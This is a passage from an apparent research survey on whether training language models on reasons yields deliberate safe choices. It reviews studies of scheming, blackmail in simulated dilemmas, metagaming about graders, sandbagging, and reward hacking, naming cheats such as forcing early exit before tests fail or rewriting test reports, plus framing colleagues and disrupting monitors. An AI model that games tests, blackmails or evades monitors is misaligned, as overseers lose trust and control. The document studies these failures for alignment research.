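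Dehaene and Naccache agree that the representations the model can put into words resemble the human workspace in being reportable, selective and available for many uses. They were less sure about ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into awareness. Gurnee and colleagues then blended two country names in the model's input. The early layers represented the mixture, while later ones settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a similar process, but they don't yet consider ignition fully demonstrated. Capacity is also hard to compare. About 25 words can be active in the model at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. But many of those words overlap in meaning, and only about six unrelated words from a list stay active.

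They stress, among other differences, that the model has no body that could produce signals of pleasure or pain, and that a conversation leaves no lasting change in its connections. The lack of a body rules out somatic markers in Damasio's literal sense, but not value signals in general.

Dehaene and Naccache also warn that being able to report something doesn't make the report accurate. When researchers examined how an earlier model added numbers, they found that its explanation described a very different method from the one it had used. A model's explanation of how it reached a choice could likewise be wrong even if an honest principle was active in the model.

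Gurnee and colleagues' most relevant finding for safe choices came from a test of restraint. They gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and told it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. The model needed an internal representation of the ready answer to avoid giving it.

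That is close to what an agent does when it avoids a tempting shortcut, although saying "France" is harmless. A safety version of the test could describe a forbidden file without naming it and tell the agent to use any other file. If removing the file's name from the early layers made the agent open the file more often, but it could still identify the file, then its restraint would depend on knowledge the agent could state.

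## Training models on safe behaviour or on the reasons for it

If explicit reasoning drives an agent's safe choices, teaching it why an action is wrong should prepare it for new situations better than showing it many examples of the right action. Developers have compared the two kinds of training, and models that learned reasons have mostly behaved better in unfamiliar tests. A disposition learned from reasons might carry over to new situations just as well as deliberation would, so these results don't show that the models deliberate.

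### Learning to apply a written policy

In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which gives a model the safety rules as text. Earlier safety training mostly showed a model good answers or scored its answers, so the model had to infer the rules.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the first stage. Developers sort requests by safety category, then give a strong reasoning model each request together with the policies that apply to it. The model writes reasoning about the policies and an answer that follows them. Developers then drop the policies from the prompt and train a model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone:

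$$\max_\theta\;\log\pi_\theta(c\mid p)+\log\pi_\theta(r\mid p,c),\qquad (c,r)\sim G(\cdot\mid p,s)$$

Here $p$ is the request, $s$ is the policy text, and $G$ is the reasoning model that writes the reasoning $c$ and the answer $r$. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, never receives $s$, so it has to recall the policy. In OpenAI's version, $\pi_\theta$ starts as the same model as $G$. Later versions often train a weaker model on a stronger one's reasoning.

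In the second stage, a judge model that has the policy scores new answers, and reinforcement learning makes compliant answers more likely.

Neither stage forces the model to base its answer on its reasoning. The first term of the formula trains it to write about the policy, and the second trains it to give the right answer after that text. If every training request about stolen cards ends in a refusal, the model can predict the refusal from the request without using the reasoning. A judge that scores the answer would still reward the refusal.

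Some models trained this way do use the reasoning, at least when they might either comply with a request or refuse it. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with this method, and in experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, its chain of thought determined the outcome of some such requests. However, the quality of the argument may matter less than expected. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on more complex reasoning did. This somewhat weakens the idea that such models learn to think a policy through.

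### A test against covert misbehaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried the method on a harder problem, covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short specification before acting. The specification bans covert actions and strategic deception, requires the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, and rules out excuses such as the greater good. Under the specification, a model that can't comply should refuse and tell a human.

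The tests included 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built them independently of the training tasks, so success required some transfer. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction, though a few serious failures remained.

The trained models quoted the specification in their reasoning, even in environments unlike those in training. OpenAI credits this reliance on principles for the transfer to new environments. The quotations fit that explanation, but a model could learn both to quote a principle and to act honestly without the quoting causing the honesty. A fair test would need a second copy of the model, trained on the same honest actions without the specification.

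OpenAI also found that the trained models more often recognised that they were in a test. The researchers then edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they added them. This is good causal evidence that explicit reasoning affected the models' choices, but the thought that affected them was "this is a test", which is not one of the principles OpenAI was trying to teach.

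The training helped much less on an internal set of chats that resembled ordinary use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable. Still, one would expect a smaller gain in realistic conversations if some of the larger gain came from the model treating the conversations as likely tests.

### Reasoning about the grader

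Part of that suspicion of being tested predates safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that trained only for capability. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training included no alignment tasks.

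Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also grew in tests where the reasoning stayed about the same length. They then compared o3 near the end of the capability training with the version that OpenAI released after alignment training:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
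|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means that the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or that it still thinks about the grader but no longer writes this down. In the second row, both metagaming and misconduct increased. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

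A model can pass alignment training by working out what the grader rewards, without considering what helps the user. Such a model chooses by explicit reasoning, but its choices would change once it concluded that nobody was checking. A developer therefore needs to know more than whether a model reasons its way to safe choices.

### The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*

The most detailed comparison of training on behaviour and training on reasons is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examines why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in the simulated company. It concludes that because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of chats without tools, a model acting as an agent fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a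 name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

They measured misconduct as the average over three fictional dilemmas, in which Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of text:

| Training set | Size in tokens | Misconduct after training |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
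| Similar dilemmas, with safe responses that discuss ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of responses, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small gain in the second row is surprising because the model declined a temptation much like those in the test in every one of that set's roughly 10,000 transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues generated the better responses in the third row by adding an instruction, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training. These responses also declined the temptation, but they discussed the model's obligations. The results were similar when the researchers cut all the sets to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

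In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, asks whether automated defences should be able to disconnect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, suggests ways to speed up the approvals, and declines to set the threshold because the grid's operators should decide. The example does not resemble an AI facing shutdown, yet training on this set worked as well as training on one 28 times its size.

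Most of the benefit came from the last step in preparing the advice, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Misconduct was 19% without that step, compared with 2% without an earlier step that improved the users' questions.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results show that the content of a response matters, not only whether it declines the temptation. The results don't quite isolate the effect of the reasons, because an instruction to oppose deception and defer to humans can also change what the model does after it declines, such as whom it informs. The rewriting step could also change the advice as well as the argument for it. A cleaner comparison would keep each action and recommendation word for word and delete only the reasons.

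### Whether the training reached other situations

A low score on the three dilemmas might mean only that the model had learned to handle that kind of dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which audits a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on these audits, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

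Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmails anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the dilemmas. All these models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

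Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, podcast transcripts and other ordinary text. Training on a large set of these documents, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

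Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, perhaps because they applied what they had learned. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character they could describe.

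Two of the other interventions weaken the case that carry-over depends on teaching reasons. Training on about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described how their characters made decisions, but Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked. They also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests. The tools were useless for the requests, and this training taught no reasons. Conduct in the dilemmas still improved somewhat faster, so variety alone can evidently help a disposition carry over to new situations.

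### "Often generalizes poorly"

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Teaching Claude Why* largely agrees, since training on dilemmas like the test was such a narrow fix. It also finds that some training does better, which the word "often" allows. But its audits covered a limited set of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on small and mid-sized models from 2025. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Lindsey writes after a run of incidents in which newer models attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A model can do well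 on every 2025 audit and still fail in a situation that no auditor anticipated.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence against the more pessimistic view in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, researchers could already measure these failures, and a fix for deception transfers more easily from one deception test to another than good character does to an unfamiliar kind of work.

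*Model Spec Midtraining* may help explain why results vary so much. After pretraining, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

The same examples of good conduct can teach a model different lessons. A coding agent that never edits tests during training might be learning to obey explicit prohibitions or to avoid misleading people about whether software works. These lessons lead to different behaviour when an edit would mislead people but nobody has forbidden it. Documents the agent read earlier could make it more likely to learn one lesson than the other.

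### Misconduct that spreads from a rewarded hack

Reward can also shape a model's broad dispositions without anyone teaching it reasons. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked, rewarding it only for passing the coding tests. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to coding.

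MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model rewarded for cheating also became misaligned in other situations. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but became much less misaligned elsewhere. If the reward had only attached a good value to each cheat, the model should have become better at cheating and changed little otherwise, whatever the prompt said.

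A simple calculation shows how permission could have this effect. Suppose pretraining left the model able to act as either of two characters, a rule-breaker $B$ or a rule-follower $G$, and training strengthens whichever character better explains a rewarded action $a$ under the prompt $q$:

$$\frac{P(B\mid a,q)}{P(G\mid a,q)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(G)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid B,q)}{P(a\mid G,q)}$$

Suppose the rule-breaker starts with a probability of 10% and the rule-follower with 90%. Suppose also that when the prompt forbids cheating, the rule-breaker cheats 80% of the time and the rule-follower 5%. One instance of cheating then raises the rule-breaker's probability to 64%. If the prompt permits cheating and both characters cheat 80% of the time, the rule-breaker's probability stays at 10%. Reinforcement learning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why rewarding the same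 action could teach a model different things depending on the prompt.

Kutasov and colleagues mention what looks like the opposite result. In some of their training data, they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses, and this reduced misconduct more than training without the instruction. By the same explanation, behaving well despite an instruction to be ruthless is stronger evidence of a rule-follower than behaving well after a neutral prompt.

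### Repeating the experiment on open models

Anthropic's training methods and model weights are private, so a team at AISI repeated the work with public ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on hard programming problems that allowed three cheats. A model could end the program before the tests could fail, create an object that counted as equal to anything, or rewrite the test report to show "passed".

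In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, and all four models learned to cheat anyway. In another, the models learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 artificial documents, and only the Olmo models went on to use them. The table shows how often those models then misbehaved in three unrelated tests, with two training runs each:

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Misaligned answers to questions about alignment |
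|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

Models that cheated in training also misbehaved in other ways, but very unevenly. In the first run, framing a colleague accounted for more than four fifths of Olmo 7B's overall misalignment score. The researchers compared each model with a copy that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its copy, but the difference for Olmo 7B was less certain because its copy had also become slightly misaligned.

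Not all the misconduct came from reward. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and became significantly less misaligned.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may not regard cheating on tests as wrong, or may not connect their actions with a stable idea of who they are. Either would keep a model from moving from "I did something bad" to "I am bad". With only three cheats, a model could also memorise each one without learning to look for cheats in general. OpenAI's study of o3 found almost no successful cheating during the capability training and no sign of a villainous persona afterwards, which fits the idea that misconduct spreads from successful cheating.

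Permission to cheat did not clearly help. Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six versions of the training prompt, fastest when the prompt encouraged it. The model framed colleagues and disrupted monitors most often under the permissive prompts, the reverse of Anthropic's result. This is weak evidence against inoculation prompting because it comes from one small model with one run for each prompt, but the method may depend on what a model has already learned about cheating.

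The team also varied $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, the Olmo models reasoned openly about the cheat. With it, they often wrote as though solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Misconduct in other tests was more common without the penalty, which is relevant to whether reasoning drives the spread.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a cheat the model has thought through affects its character more than one it has memorised. If so, reasoning during training would have left a disposition behind. But the penalty is meant to keep the model close to how it was before, which could limit how far the cheating affects its other behaviour, whatever the model writes. They also warn that misleading reasoning may make misconduct harder for the tests to detect, and their evidence comes from only a few runs.

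### What carrying over can prove

Models that learn to cheat can go on to misbehave in other ways, which shows that broad generalisation doesn't require teaching the reasons for an action. Training on reasons carries over better than training on examples, but this doesn't show that the model works through those reasons when it chooses. A child whose parents explain why cruelty is wrong may grow up to recoil from it without recalling the explanation. Training on reasons could similarly link many different situations to one internal state that marks them as bad.

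This worry applies to *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues turned extended thinking off in the datasets of dilemmas and advice. The reasoning that worked so well was the explanation Claude gave the user, so the training never had Claude practise deliberating privately before a decision.

The trained model did deliberate in the test. Before training, a model that chose blackmail typically called it an ethical grey area and went ahead for the sake of its goal. After training on advice, one sample listed five options, rejected blackmail as coercion and accepted the shutdown. That argument may have produced the choice, or the model may have a strong aversion to coercion and explain itself this way because it trained on thousands of careful explanations.

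To separate the two, researchers could train one copy on examples and another on reasons, then test both with reasoning switched on and off. Let $m$ be the rate of misconduct, with subscripts for the training and the test condition:

$$D=\big(m_{\text{examples, on}}-m_{\text{reasons, on}}\big)-\big(m_{\text{examples, off}}-m_{\text{reasons, off}}\big)$$

$D$ is how much of the advantage of teaching reasons disappears when the model can't write out its reasoning. Suppose the rates with reasoning on are 15% and 3%, an advantage of 12 points. If the rates with reasoning off are 16% and 5%, $D$ is 1 point, and teaching reasons helps almost as much without written reasoning. If they are 16% and 15%, $D$ is 11 points, and nearly all the advantage depends on written reasoning.

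Kutasov and colleagues didn't cross the two factors in this way. In the nearest existing result, Ri and colleagues found that models usually kept the same majority outcome with reasoning turned off. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, so even a model trained by deliberative alignment seems to reach its usual decision on most requests without writing anything first, though its reasoning can still determine the outcome on the rest. However, the study had no matching copy trained only on examples, and single requests are much simpler than the dilemmas. Ri and colleagues also tested several methods that train models to think about safety. These mainly increased refusals and did not make the models deliberate noticeably more.

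A model can still reason silently when its written reasoning is switched off, so a small $D$ could mean that it applies its principles without writing them down. Removing concepts, as Gurnee and colleagues did after counterfactual reflection training, comes closer to settling whether it does. Researchers could do the same to a model trained on advice by suppressing words such as "coercion" and "privacy" while it reads the emails about the affair. As a control, they could suppress irrelevant words that are equally active.

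Researchers could also give the copy trained on examples and the copy trained on reasons the opening of each other's deliberation, then let each continue. If the benefit comes from the written argument, each copy should act in line with the opening it was given. If it comes from a disposition, the copy trained on reasons should still avoid blackmail after an opening that leans towards it, perhaps by changing direction partway through. The openings would have to stop before stating a decision, since a model tends to follow through on a decision already in its text.

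The method in *Model Spec Midtraining* would allow an even sharper test. One copy of a model could train on documents explaining that agents leave tests alone because altered results mislead the people who rely on them, and another on documents explaining that agents do so because operators forbid edits. Both copies would then train on the same examples. Researchers could then give them a new task in which the operator permits edits to the tests but a customer will rely on the results. If each copy has learned its own reason, the first should leave the tests alone, while the second might edit them.

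That result alone would fit two different dispositions. To distinguish them, the researchers would next tell the first copy that the test results are for a private exercise and that nobody will rely on them. If the copy can repeat this and has no reason to doubt it, but still won't change the tests, then it learned an aversion from the reason and kept the aversion when the reason no longer applied.
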